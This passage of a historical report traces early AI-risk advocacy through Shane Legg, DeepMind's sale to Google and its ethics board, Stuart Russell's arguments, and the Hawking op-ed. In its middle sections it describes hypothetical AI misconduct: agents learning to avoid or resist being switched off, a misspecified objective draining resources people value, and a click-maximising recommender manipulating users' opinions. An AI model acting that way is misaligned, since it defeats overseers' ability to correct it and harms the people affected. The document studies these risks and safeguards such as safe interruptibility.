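Kruel also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg said it depended on the period. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he offered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because he expected a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people to do so efficiently. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. That phrase became famous, but the range from 5% to 50% better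 shows how worried and unsure he was, because the phrase only ranks the dangers.

He was equally unsure how fast a machine would improve. As in his Halloween talk, he expected the team that understood a human-level system to scale it up before the machine began improving itself. After that, progress "could be very fast, could be impossible". He also repeated his old complaint about trying to solve Friendliness first.

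Legg told Kruel that the main obstacle to serious study of AGI risk was cultural, not financial. He thought the subject would stay on the fringe until AI had advanced enough for people to expect human-level machines in their own lifetimes. If he was right, attention would have grown after 2014 even without *Superintelligence*, because AI was advancing quickly. He didn't entirely welcome that prospect, because he thought an arms race might result if companies and governments started to panic in secret.

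### Three founders with different worries

Legg feared losing control of a machine. According to Mallaby, Hassabis never belonged to the crowd that talked about the singularity, but he shared its assumption that AI would be safest if a single project built it, rather than rivals racing each other. He imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre, rather like the Manhattan Project.

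Suleyman pressed hardest of the three for outside oversight of Google. His later projects suggest he cared most about how people would use AI and who would hold them to account. By 2016 he ran DeepMind's applied work and had set up an independent panel to review its dealings with British hospitals. Much of this concerns harms AI could do while people remained firmly in control of it, so it falls outside this report's definition of AI risk.

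The evidence about Hassabis and Suleyman is weaker than the evidence about Legg, whose writings or remarks from before DeepMind was founded survive. Much of what is known about Hassabis's early views comes from a book published in 2026, after he gave its author unusual access, and founders may remember their motives as better than they were.

Legg used job interviews at DeepMind to spread the concern. He told TIME that he would bring up AGI's dangers and how soon it might arrive, to see how applicants reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, said talking to him made her worry about her children's future.

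Few researchers wanted to work on the problem. Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that the man would only work part-time because he thought giving up his other research could hurt his career. He worried about this even though he had already published on AGI safety. DeepMind could attract AI researchers who thought AGI was possible, but in the year before *Superintelligence* it had not made safety a respectable specialism.

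Legg also said he had known Dario Amodei since about 2005 and had talked with him on and off about AGI safety. Amodei, the sceptic on Karnofsky's 2011 call with Tallinn, therefore had a friend in the field who took the danger seriously, and he did not depend on the Singularity Institute or Bostrom to hear about it.

### What Google agreed to

On Sunday 26 January 2014 the technology news site The Information reported that Google was buying DeepMind and had agreed to set up an ethics board. Its reporter, Amir Efrati, cited two people familiar with the deal, who said the board would make sure nobody abused the technology. Google confirmed the purchase the next day but would say nothing more, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The public therefore learned of the board from a leak, and neither company had planned to announce anything about AI risk.

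Reports differed on the price, which ranged from $400 million to more than $500 million, and on what the ethics board could do. SlashGear's *Google's acquisition of AI startup DeepMind reportedly leads to ethics board plans* reported that DeepMind had pushed for the board, which would decide what Google could use the technology for. Two years later, Sam Shead (2016) wrote in *Business Insider* that the founders had refused to sell unless Google promised to look into the ethics of what it was buying. A board that can forbid a product is a much stronger safeguard than a promise to look into the ethics, and Google and DeepMind did not publish the terms.

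Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2017 that Google's offer was not the best financially, as far as he knew, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board. He had not taken part in the negotiations. In Mallaby's account, Facebook offered more, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis was also tired of raising money. Safety was evidently one condition of the sale, but the founders had other good reasons to prefer Google.

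### Extinction in the headlines

The leaked story was about abuse, which suggests people misusing a tool. Journalists added the risk of extinction. In *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction* (2014), published in the *Huffington Post* on 29 January, Bianca Bosker confirmed that the board was planned and quoted what Legg had told Kruel in 2011. Very few people outside LessWrong can have read those answers when Kruel published them, but they became news because Google bought DeepMind.

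Others were less sure what the board was for. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, an article for *Forbes*, Patrick Lin and Evan Selinger (2014) asked what DeepMind could be so worried about. They mentioned Google's recent purchase of robot makers, one of which had military contracts, and wondered whether the board was an ordinary precaution or a last attempt to save humanity. In a comment that appears in Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*, Lin said such a board should simply raise issues that software designers might miss. *Popular Science* put the joke "So we're good! Nothing to worry about here" under the headline of its article *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*.

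Google's purchase of DeepMind was itself a news event about AI risk. Several large publications covered it within about ten days, and the *New York Times* linked to LessWrong in its coverage. It came before *Superintelligence*, the Hawking op-ed and Musk's first warnings on television, so it belongs in the baseline of what would have happened without the book. In its newsletter, MIRI called the purchase the big AI news of the month and told supporters that Legg was far from the only person at DeepMind who cared about safety.

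But reporters had little material to draw on. When Kruel asked Legg for a follow-up interview, Legg replied that DeepMind was not talking to the media. Some articles treated extinction as a joke, and others were mainly about military robots or Google's power. A reader could have followed the whole story without seeing an argument for why a machine might turn against people. *Superintelligence* contained such an argument, and the sale had just given editors a reason to be interested in it.

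Later in 2014 Hassabis discussed the board in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, quoted by 9to5Google, and said that Google needed to be aware of the possible downsides of advanced AI. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he said, laughing, but "we are on the first rungs of the ladder." Legg had told Kruel in 2011 that a machine able to learn a really wide range of games from visual input, and to transfer its understanding between them, would mean that human-level AI was getting close.

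### What became of the board

The board's only known meeting took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Hassabis hoped it would keep AI in one careful project, but it helped to start a rival one. The guests, who included Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans. Four months later, Musk and others announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry and believed the two men had used what they heard to double-cross him.

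In January 2016 a *Guardian* reporter asked Hassabis whether he would release any information about the board. Hassabis replied that it was an internal board, that it had convened, and that its purpose for the moment was to educate its own members. It is odd to call a meeting with Musk and Hoffman internal, since neither worked for Google. He may have meant only that the discussions were confidential, or he may have been talking about another group. The newspaper asked again several times over the following year, but Hassabis told it nothing more on the record. In March 2019, when Google set up a separate council of outside advisers, Shead's *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council* (2019) still described the original board as a mystery.

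Hassabis and Suleyman also tried to make DeepMind independent of Google. Despite what had happened at SpaceX, they recruited Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards this (Mallaby, *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Axios, 2026). Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the company go. Google kept it, and in April 2023 merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups.

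The promise of a board drew far more attention than the board itself. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction, cited the condition DeepMind had put on its sale two years earlier as its first evidence that people in the real world worried about superintelligence. Reporters complained about the board's secrecy, which also kept them from learning what its members feared or had decided.

In 2017 the *Guardian* explained why a company might want such a board by summarising *Superintelligence* and quoting Bostrom, who defended the secrecy and said it was more important to do the job well than quickly. Three years earlier, Bosker had used Legg's emailed answers for the same purpose. Judging from these two examples, the book changed whom journalists quoted, but the story they were covering came from DeepMind.

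DeepMind's researchers published more than its board did. In June 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) released "Safely Interruptible Agents", a paper on how to stop a learning machine without teaching it to avoid being stopped. Their example was a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or do the more useful job of fetching boxes from outside. If it earns 6 points for sorting and 10 for fetching, it should fetch. But if it rains half the time, and its owner switches it off and carries it inside whenever it gets wet, fetching earns only 5 points on average. The robot then learns to stay indoors, even on dry days, because the owner's interruptions have changed the task.

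Orseau and Armstrong showed that the problem depends on how the machine learns. In Q-learning, the machine judges a situation by the best action available in it, so its estimate does not fall when a person forces it to do something else. In a related method, Sarsa, the machine judges a situation by the action it actually takes next, so forced actions lower its estimate, though a small change to the method fixes this. They also proved that even an ideal agent similar to AIXI could be made interruptible. Their work dealt directly with a danger Bostrom had described, that a machine could have a reason to resist being switched off.

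The paper shows that DeepMind and FHI were working together by 2016, but not that they needed *Superintelligence* to do so. Legg had given a seminar in Oxford on the brain and AGI in March 2010, according to the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). FHI was part of that school, so the two groups could easily have met without the book.

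### Did the founders talk up the danger?

Soon after the sale, an unnamed machine learning researcher told the technology site *Re/code* that the ethics board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that AI was very far from needing one. This is a serious objection to taking the founders' stated fears as sincere. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which appeals to investors. It also implies that someone responsible must oversee the product, which makes the founder look important.

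Legg's record suggests that his warnings were not marketing. He wrote about the dangers of superintelligence in his 2008 thesis, two years before he co-founded DeepMind and six years before Google bought it. His answers to Kruel don't read like a sales pitch either, because he kept saying that he did not know.

The reply is less convincing for 2009 onwards. By then Legg was writing about how to fund AGI teams, and by 2011 he was running one. The investors most likely to support him were unusually open to talk of AI risk. Thiel had already funded Yudkowsky, and the Singularity Institute had persuaded Tallinn that AGI might kill him. A reputation for worrying about AI risk could have helped Legg with this small group.

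Talking about the subject was a handicap with almost everyone else. Applicants thought it was mad, and the company's first safety researcher feared for his career. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in the field, thought even his forecast of human-level AI was "pretty crazy". Legg also stayed interested after he had made his money. Fortune (2025) reported on a DeepMind paper he co-wrote about the severe harm AGI could do. By then such warnings had become common among AI companies, so the paper is weaker evidence of his sincerity than his thesis.

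The evidence about Hassabis is weaker, because no comparable statement of his from before 2010 is on record. Mallaby told Axios that critics usually accuse Hassabis of wanting so badly to get to AI first that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Fear may even have added to that ambition, since someone who believes that AGI is dangerous, and that he would handle it more carefully than his rivals, has a reason to build it first.

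However, the founders' motives don't change the baseline much. If they were sincere, they would have kept warning people without *Superintelligence*. If they wanted money and status, they had found by January 2014 that they could issue warnings and still get both, so they didn't need Bostrom's book to continue.

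## Stuart Russell's case to his fellow AI researchers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was better placed than Yudkowsky, Legg or Bostrom to persuade AI researchers, because many of them had learned the subject from his textbook. Almost twenty years before *Superintelligence* came out, he first asked in print what would happen if the field succeeded. By the end of 2013, he had told an audience in London that success might be the last event in human history.

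### What the profession had already said

Stuart Russell took the question of what happens if AI succeeds from David Lodge's novel *Small World*. In the novel, a young literary theorist confuses a panel of famous critics by asking what follows if everyone agrees with them. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on AI risk, thinking that someone could ask the leaders of AI much the same thing. He and Peter Norvig called the last section of their textbook, first published in 1995, "What If We Do Succeed?" They mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most of his colleagues had no interest in AI's long-term effects, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014).

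AI researchers formally took up the subject in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AI society AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng but not Russell. They talked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), welcomed the symbolism but thought the two situations very different. The biologists had paused their research after suddenly gaining a new power, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

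Most of the panel doubted that machines would design ever better machines in an "intelligence explosion", or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panellists also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could judge how likely one was. In July 2009 Horvitz, Selman and six other panellists presented the findings at IJCAI, one of the field's main conferences, according to the programme for the session, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

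Russell later told GiveWell that the panel's main conclusion was that the technology was too far off to worry about. Horvitz and Selman had gone further, reporting that the panel thought the radical outcomes improbable, which is a reason not to worry later either.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk, Selman recalled that the panel had thought the warnings from outside AI alarmist. He reported that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. He had no survey to support this, and he may have been hearing mostly from colleagues who shared his interest. Still, he had co-chaired the sceptical panel, and he attributed the change to technical progress, which would have continued without Bostrom's book.

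### When Russell changed his mind

In one version of Russell's story, he changed his mind about AI risk in 2013, in a London talk and during a stay in Paris. If that version is right, *Superintelligence* can't have caused the change, because it was published in July 2014.

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream of AI research and was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he first presented his ideas in public, to an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: everyone dies, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilisation visits, or people invent superintelligent AI. He chose AI because it could help people avoid the first and achieve the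 second and third. He also compared its arrival to the aliens' arrival. If aliens sent word that they would land in thirty to fifty years, there would be pandemonium, but hardly anyone was reacting to AI.

Russell was already worried about AI when an idea about what machines should aim for came to him on the Paris metro. The Paris part of the account mixes up these two events. He held a chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014, according to O'Reilly's *Stuart Russell*, so he may well have been living there when he became worried. The idea came later, when he was on his way to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that the purpose of AI was in some sense the quality of human experience. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) dates this to 2014, and *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article based on an interview with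 him, to a winter evening that year.

Russell published his account of 2013 six years later and may have misremembered the date. GiveWell's notes from a conversation with him on 28 February 2014 are better evidence, because they predate *Superintelligence* by four months. Russell argued that AI risk needed attention immediately. He thought the case for waiting had weakened over the previous five to ten years, because progress had sped up and a company could earn billions from a marginal improvement in an algorithm. He also brought up Bostrom's paperclip argument, and GiveWell listed Bostrom among the other people to consult. So Russell's concern was independent of the book, though he already knew Bostrom's earlier work. In April he made his view widely known by signing the op-ed with Hawking, which reused a line from the Dulwich talk.

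### The variable that the objective leaves out

Russell gave the most compact version of his argument in November 2014. It starts from AI researchers' own definition of their work, which is to build machines that make good decisions. They judge a decision by how well they expect it to score on an objective that a person has supplied. Russell noticed that they put great effort into maximising the score and very little into specifying the objective.

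Russell claims that when a machine's objective depends on only some of the features of the world it can influence, the machine will often push the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those other features, they may hate the result.

For example, a machine might divide 100 units of water a day between farms and a town. Each use produces a benefit of 10√w from w units of water, so the first few units do the most good. The programmer programs the machine to maximise the benefit from crops but forgets to include the town.

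| Plan | Water for farms | Water for town | Machine's score (crops) | Total benefit to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| Machine that can move only 10 units | 60 | 40 | 77.5 | 140.7 |
| Machine that controls all the water | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The machine that controls all the water raises its score by 41% and leaves people 29% worse off. It diverts the town's water because the farms can use it, not out of hostility to the town. The weaker machine has the same faulty objective but leaves people only 0.5% worse off. Its owners might not notice the fault, and might take the better harvest as a reason to give it control of the whole supply.

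The word "often" matters in Russell's claim because the argument applies only when the things people care about compete with the objective, as the town competes with the farms for water. The machine has no reason to repaint the town hall, because the colour makes no difference to crops. A machine with little power would affect few of the things people care about, but a very powerful one might affect nearly all of them, since people need land, energy and materials for almost everything they value. The programmer could add the town to the objective but might still forget something else, such as the fish in the river.

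Russell added Omohundro and Bostrom's point that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. In slides for a later talk, *AI: The Story So Far*, he explained that death isn't bad in itself for a robot, but that it's "just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead".

Russell's version of the case for AI risk suited his colleagues better than Yudkowsky's did, because they could accept it without believing that a machine would rewrite itself to superhuman intelligence in days. Anyone who had trained a program to maximise a score had probably seen it find a high-scoring solution that nobody wanted. But Russell's argument, like Yudkowsky's, is weaker if machines improve slowly.

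### The Edge exchange of November 2014

Russell made this argument in a debate on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had started the debate by attacking the recent warnings by Hawking and Musk. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that fear of a machine takeover was a kind of religious story that people had added to ordinary engineering.

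Lanier's best example was automatic translation. The programs match new text against examples from millions of human translators. Because slang and current events keep changing, companies have to collect new examples every day. They present the result as a machine that understands language and pay nothing to the translators, whose incomes are falling even though the system can't work without them. If Lanier was right, people who worried about superintelligence were helping to hide what companies were already doing. He also blamed exaggerated claims about AI for the field's repeated slumps, in which disappointed investors withdrew their money, ruining careers.

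Others in the debate objected on different grounds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the danger was centuries away, if it existed at all. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought people who feared a takeover were imagining a machine with the psychology of an ambitious male. In his view, a mind can be intelligent without wanting to dominate.

Russell called his reply "Of Myths and Moonshine". On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a speech dismissing the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. The next day, Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that a breakthrough may come within hours of an expert calling it impossible, whereas Brooks had suggested centuries.

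The story is a good answer to anyone who is certain that a technology is impossible, but it is less useful for deciding when to start worrying. Szilard had his idea within a day, but he did not demonstrate the necessary reaction in uranium until March 1939, so physicists had five and a half years to think about the dangers. Russell also chose a case in which the sceptic was wrong, and experts have often been right to doubt a technology. But he thought a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance that AI would end in disaster was enough to justify work on the problem.

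Russell largely agreed with Pinker that machines would not spontaneously become evil, but complained that many contributors were refuting that idea while ignoring Omohundro and Bostrom. He saw the danger in machines competently pursuing a faulty objective. Pinker's point even supports Russell's case, because if intelligence doesn't make a machine want to dominate, it doesn't make it kind either.

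Russell did not answer Lanier's complaint about translators, but in *Human Compatible* he took up another of Lanier's targets, the programs that recommend things to people online. Lanier had complained that nobody could tell how far these programs measured people's tastes and how far they manipulated them. Russell describes a program that maximises clicks and learns to change its users' opinions, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. He treats this present harm as a small example of the danger he fears, which weakens the charge that present harms and future dangers compete for attention. This argument does not cover the translators, who are harmed by a company's decision about whom to pay.

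The debate would probably have happened without *Superintelligence*. John Brockman, Edge's editor, wrote in his introduction that news about Musk and Hawking had prompted Lanier. The report he cited dates from 21 June 2014, twelve days before the book came out in Britain. But Brockman added that the book was informing the conversation "in part", and Russell named Bostrom in his reply, so the book may have made the debate larger or better informed.

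### Is it too early to worry?

Many AI researchers accepted that a superintelligence might be dangerous but saw no point in working on the problem yet. Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel and worked with Russell on machine learning, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in his slides that, in Ng's analogy, the field was spending billions to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. He also asked when people should start to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066.

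The asteroid comparison has a weakness, because astronomers would know when the asteroid would arrive and the physics of deflecting it, whereas researchers in 2014 did not know what kind of machine they would have to make safe. Russell admitted something close to this when he told GiveWell that the main obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework. He proposed sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat of one or two weeks to create one. He expected them to need a few more years before they had useful results and could hope for money from government science agencies.

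In 2016 a Stanford panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", according to a summary of the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*. Russell was scathing about this kind of reassurance in a later podcast interview, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. He thought his colleagues were being defensive and using arguments that a five-year-old could refute, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't destroyed the world. But Russell did not think the threat was imminent either. He expected superhuman AI to require several more breakthroughs and thought it was unlikely within a few years. He disagreed with the panel more about how many years of preparation to allow than about when superhuman AI would arrive.

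### Learning what people want

In January 2015 Russell published another essay on Edge, this time about a possible solution. He used the term "value alignment" for the task of making an AI system's objectives match what people really want. Since nobody can write down everything people want, he proposed that machines learn it from what people do.

He had worked since 1998 on a suitable technique called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone's behaviour and infers the reward that person seems to be pursuing. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee at that hour. The robot learns this so that it can help its owner, and does not come to want coffee itself.

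Russell gave several reasons for optimism. Machines could learn from the vast record in books, films and news reports of what people do and what others think of it, and they could share what they learn. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said companies also had a strong commercial reason to solve the problem, since one robot that put the family cat in the oven for dinner could destroy the market for household robots. But he admitted that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, so their behaviour is a poor guide to their values. He also did not know how much a small error in those values would matter once a machine became far more capable.

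Russell found the remaining piece, uncertainty, a few months after his idea on the metro, when he discussed inverse reinforcement learning with Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry. He realised that a machine that knew it was unsure of people's preferences would have a reason to find out more about them. Bostrom therefore had some part in Russell's solution, but through this conversation rather than through *Superintelligence*.

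With colleagues at Berkeley, Russell later applied the idea to the off-switch. A robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie thinks the room is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to +60 to her, an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Harriet will approve the booking six times in ten, and the room will then be worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she will stop Robbie and get 0. Asking her is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, more than the 10 Robbie expects from booking without permission.

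So Robbie does better by letting Harriet switch it off. Russell and his colleagues proved that this holds in general unless the robot is certain of what she would decide. The result depends on Harriet knowing her own interests. If she often stopped the robot by mistake, it could do better by ignoring her. Russell counts human irrationality among the main difficulties for his approach.

### From a Cambridge lecture to a research centre

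On 15 May 2015 Russell gave a public lecture at Trinity College, Cambridge, hosted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It sold out in advance. The abstract in CSER's *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015) begins with the warnings by Hawking, Musk and Gates and does not mention Bostrom. Russell acknowledged that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed these warnings, and argued that their field needed a fundamental change of direction.

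Russell told the audience that civil engineering does not have one group that builds bridges and another that makes sure they stay up. Nuclear fusion researchers likewise treat containment as part of their job. He wanted AI researchers to think of safety the same way, so that "AI" would mean AI that benefits people. Yudkowsky had told Legg in 2008 that safety had to be part of a machine's design, but Yudkowsky had no standing to tell AI researchers how to define their profession.

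Russell also reached the profession through *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out possible research projects and accompanied the open letter on the same subject, which Russell had drafted that January.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then recommended a grant of $342,727 for Russell's project on value alignment (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*). In August 2016 he opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy (Longterm Wiki, *Stuart Russell*). This funding, about sixteen times the earlier grant, allowed students to work on AI risk at one of the world's leading computer science departments. Russell would have wanted such a centre without *Superintelligence*, but he needed a funder, and the book may have affected how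 soon he found one.

### What a textbook author could do

Russell told GiveWell in 2014 that AI researchers associated AI risk with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials. They could put Bostrom, a philosopher, in that category, but hardly Russell, whose textbook more than 1,300 universities used. The computer scientist Judea Pearl drew a similar contrast when he endorsed Russell's book *Human Compatible*, writing that it had made him a convert and that Russell was a leading authority on AI "unlike outside alarmists and futurists". Publishers print such comments to sell books, but Pearl was admitting that he had still been unconvinced five years after *Superintelligence* came out.

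Russell could also suggest research for his colleagues to do. A researcher who accepted Bostrom's argument in 2014 might still not have known what to work on. Inverse reinforcement learning already had algorithms and theorems that a doctoral student could extend.

Russell's authority was not enough by itself, since he had been just as much an expert in the late 1990s, when his workshop attracted so little interest. Between then and 2014, machines learned to recognise speech and images, and DeepMind's program taught itself to play Atari games. This supports Selman's view that progress changed people's minds, and it suggests that Russell would have found a more willing audience in 2015 with or without the book. But around the time of *Human Compatible*, the NZ Herald still called him "something of an outlier" among AI researchers.

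Surveys give a rough idea of how far opinion moved. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller questioned several groups of experts, including the 100 most cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. On average those 29 put the chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity at 8%. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their median answer to a similar question was 5%. These results give no sign of a large increase in concern. They don't show a decrease either, because the two groups were different and a few very high answers raise an average but not a median.

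Etzioni ran a smaller survey in 2016 for his *MIT Technology Review* article against Bostrom. Of the 80 AAAI fellows who replied, 92.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Etzioni took this as evidence that experts were not worried. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, objected that he had only asked when superintelligence would arrive, and that someone who expects it in forty years can still worry about it now.

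Grace and colleagues quoted the central passage of Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" in their survey and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. About 39% of those who answered called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, 31% called it moderately important, and 30% thought it unimportant or not real. Nobody had asked the question before *Superintelligence*, so these figures can't show whether opinion had changed. The survey also named Russell, whose reputation may have influenced the answers. Although most respondents considered the problem at least moderately important, 63% rated working on it now as less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

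## The op-ed by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

In 2014 Russell signed a short article about AI with three physicists: Stephen Hawking of Cambridge, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of MIT. The *Huffington Post* ran it in April and the *Independent* on 1 May, two months before *Superintelligence* came out. Newspapers reported it as a warning from Hawking, but it began as a project of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark was just setting up.

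### How FLI started

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) traces the Future of Life Institute to his New Year's resolution for 2014, which was to stop complaining about anything unless he had thought seriously about what he could do about it himself. On a book tour that January, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a non-profit that would try to steer technology in a good direction. She wanted a name as unlike "Doom & Gloom Institute" as possible, and Bostrom's institute was already using "Future of Humanity".

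On 22 January they recruited the physicist Anthony Aguirre over dinner in Santa Cruz. The next week Tegmark visited DeepMind in London, which Google had just bought, and left with a gut feeling that its founders might succeed. The following evening he described his plan to Jaan Tallinn, who agreed within an hour to donate up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, soon joined as the fifth founder.

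The founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held regular brainstorming meetings at Tegmark's house with dozens of students and professors, and turned the highest-rated ideas into projects. The op-ed was the first of these. They celebrated FLI's incorporation on 23 May, about five weeks after the article first appeared, and the institute dates its launch event at MIT to the next day. Tallinn's money and the visit to DeepMind both helped the institute get started, but Superintelligence can't have, because it wasn't on sale yet.

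### Who wrote the article

Tegmark does not say who drafted the op-ed, but the wording suggests that he wrote much of it. Several sentences closely follow *Life As We Know It*, his answer to the Edge website's annual question for 2013. In that piece he wrote that no physical law stops particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does, imagined machines outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and out-manipulating leaders, and called their arrival possibly the best or worst thing ever to happen to life as we know it. The op-ed repeats all of this with small changes.

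Other lines, including the comparison with aliens, came from Russell's Dulwich talk the previous November. Hawking and Wilczek may also have contributed, but no passage is recognisably theirs.

Tegmark asked for more in an earlier essay than in the op-ed. He estimated that humanity spent less than a millionth of its resources on preventing disasters such as asteroid strikes. He thought even a 1% chance of a singularity within our lifetime would justify spending at least 1% of GDP on studying it, more than ten thousand times as much. The two percentages need not match, because the right amount also depends on how much the spending would reduce the danger. In the op-ed, he and his co-authors left out the figure and asked readers only to think about what they could do.

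### Why a film

*Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), the first version of the article, came out on the opening weekend of the film *Transcendence*. In the film, Johnny Depp plays a dying AI researcher whose wife uploads his brain to a computer, producing a superintelligent machine. The article began by warning readers not to dismiss such machines as science fiction. An editor could treat it as a comment on a new film, which is easier to get published than an essay on a danger that may be decades away.

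The film also gave journalists a reason to call AI researchers. Russell and the neuroscientist Christof Koch discussed it at length in The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines* (2014), a public radio story from 19 May. Koch thought AI research, if it succeeded, might threaten humanity's existence in fifty to a hundred years. Russell had found that senior people in his field who had never expressed concern publicly were starting to take the issue seriously in private.

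The film got AI risk on the air but also confused the subject. Both men thought its science was absurd. Koch pointed out that researchers could not yet accurately simulate the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. The headline was about conscious machines, but Russell knew of nobody in AI who was seriously trying to build one, and a machine can be dangerous without being conscious.

### The argument in order

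The article begins with recent successes, such as self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants like Siri. It attributes them to an arms race among technology companies and says they will probably look minor compared with future advances. It argues that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history because AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, but that it could also be the last event.

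The authors then discuss the dangers in chronological order. The nearest is autonomous weapons that choose their own targets, and they note that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had called for a treaty banning them. The next is economic upheaval, for which they cite *The Second Machine Age* by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Neither is AI risk in the sense used here.

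On the longer-term danger, the authors argue that machines could in principle surpass people, because brains are made of particles and no physical law prevents better arrangements of them. They credit the mathematician Irving Good with realising in 1965 that such machines could keep improving their own design, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with calling the result a singularity. They write that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, but its long-term effects depend on "whether it can be controlled at all".

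The op-ed then uses Russell's comparison with aliens, in which people respond to the news that aliens are coming by promising to leave the lights on. The comparison assumes that superhuman machines are coming, but the op-ed has argued only that they are possible. It ends with a complaint about the lack of serious research outside the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), FHI, MIRI and FLI.

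The article never explains why a machine that people could not control would harm them. It does not mention badly chosen goals or competition for resources, so readers largely had to trust that the four distinguished scientists had good reason to worry. *Superintelligence* explained the danger at length two months later, and so did Russell's essay on Edge that November.

### The institutes behind it

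CSER dates its founding to 2012. Its founders were Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. In his *New York Times* essay *My Route to Existential Risk*, Price describes how a conversation with Tallinn in a Danish taxi led to the centre. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge and already knew Rees, who had long warned about the dangers of technology, especially biotechnology. Tallinn thus brought the worry about AI to two well-placed academics who could bring in others, such as Hawking.

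CSER announced the op-ed as the work of its advisers Hawking, Russell and Tegmark. In *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, an obituary published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Tegmark writes that Hawking was also a founding member of FLI's scientific advisory board. The short biographies in the *Independent* give only the authors' university posts, prizes and books, so readers could not tell that the authors were recommending two of their own institutes.

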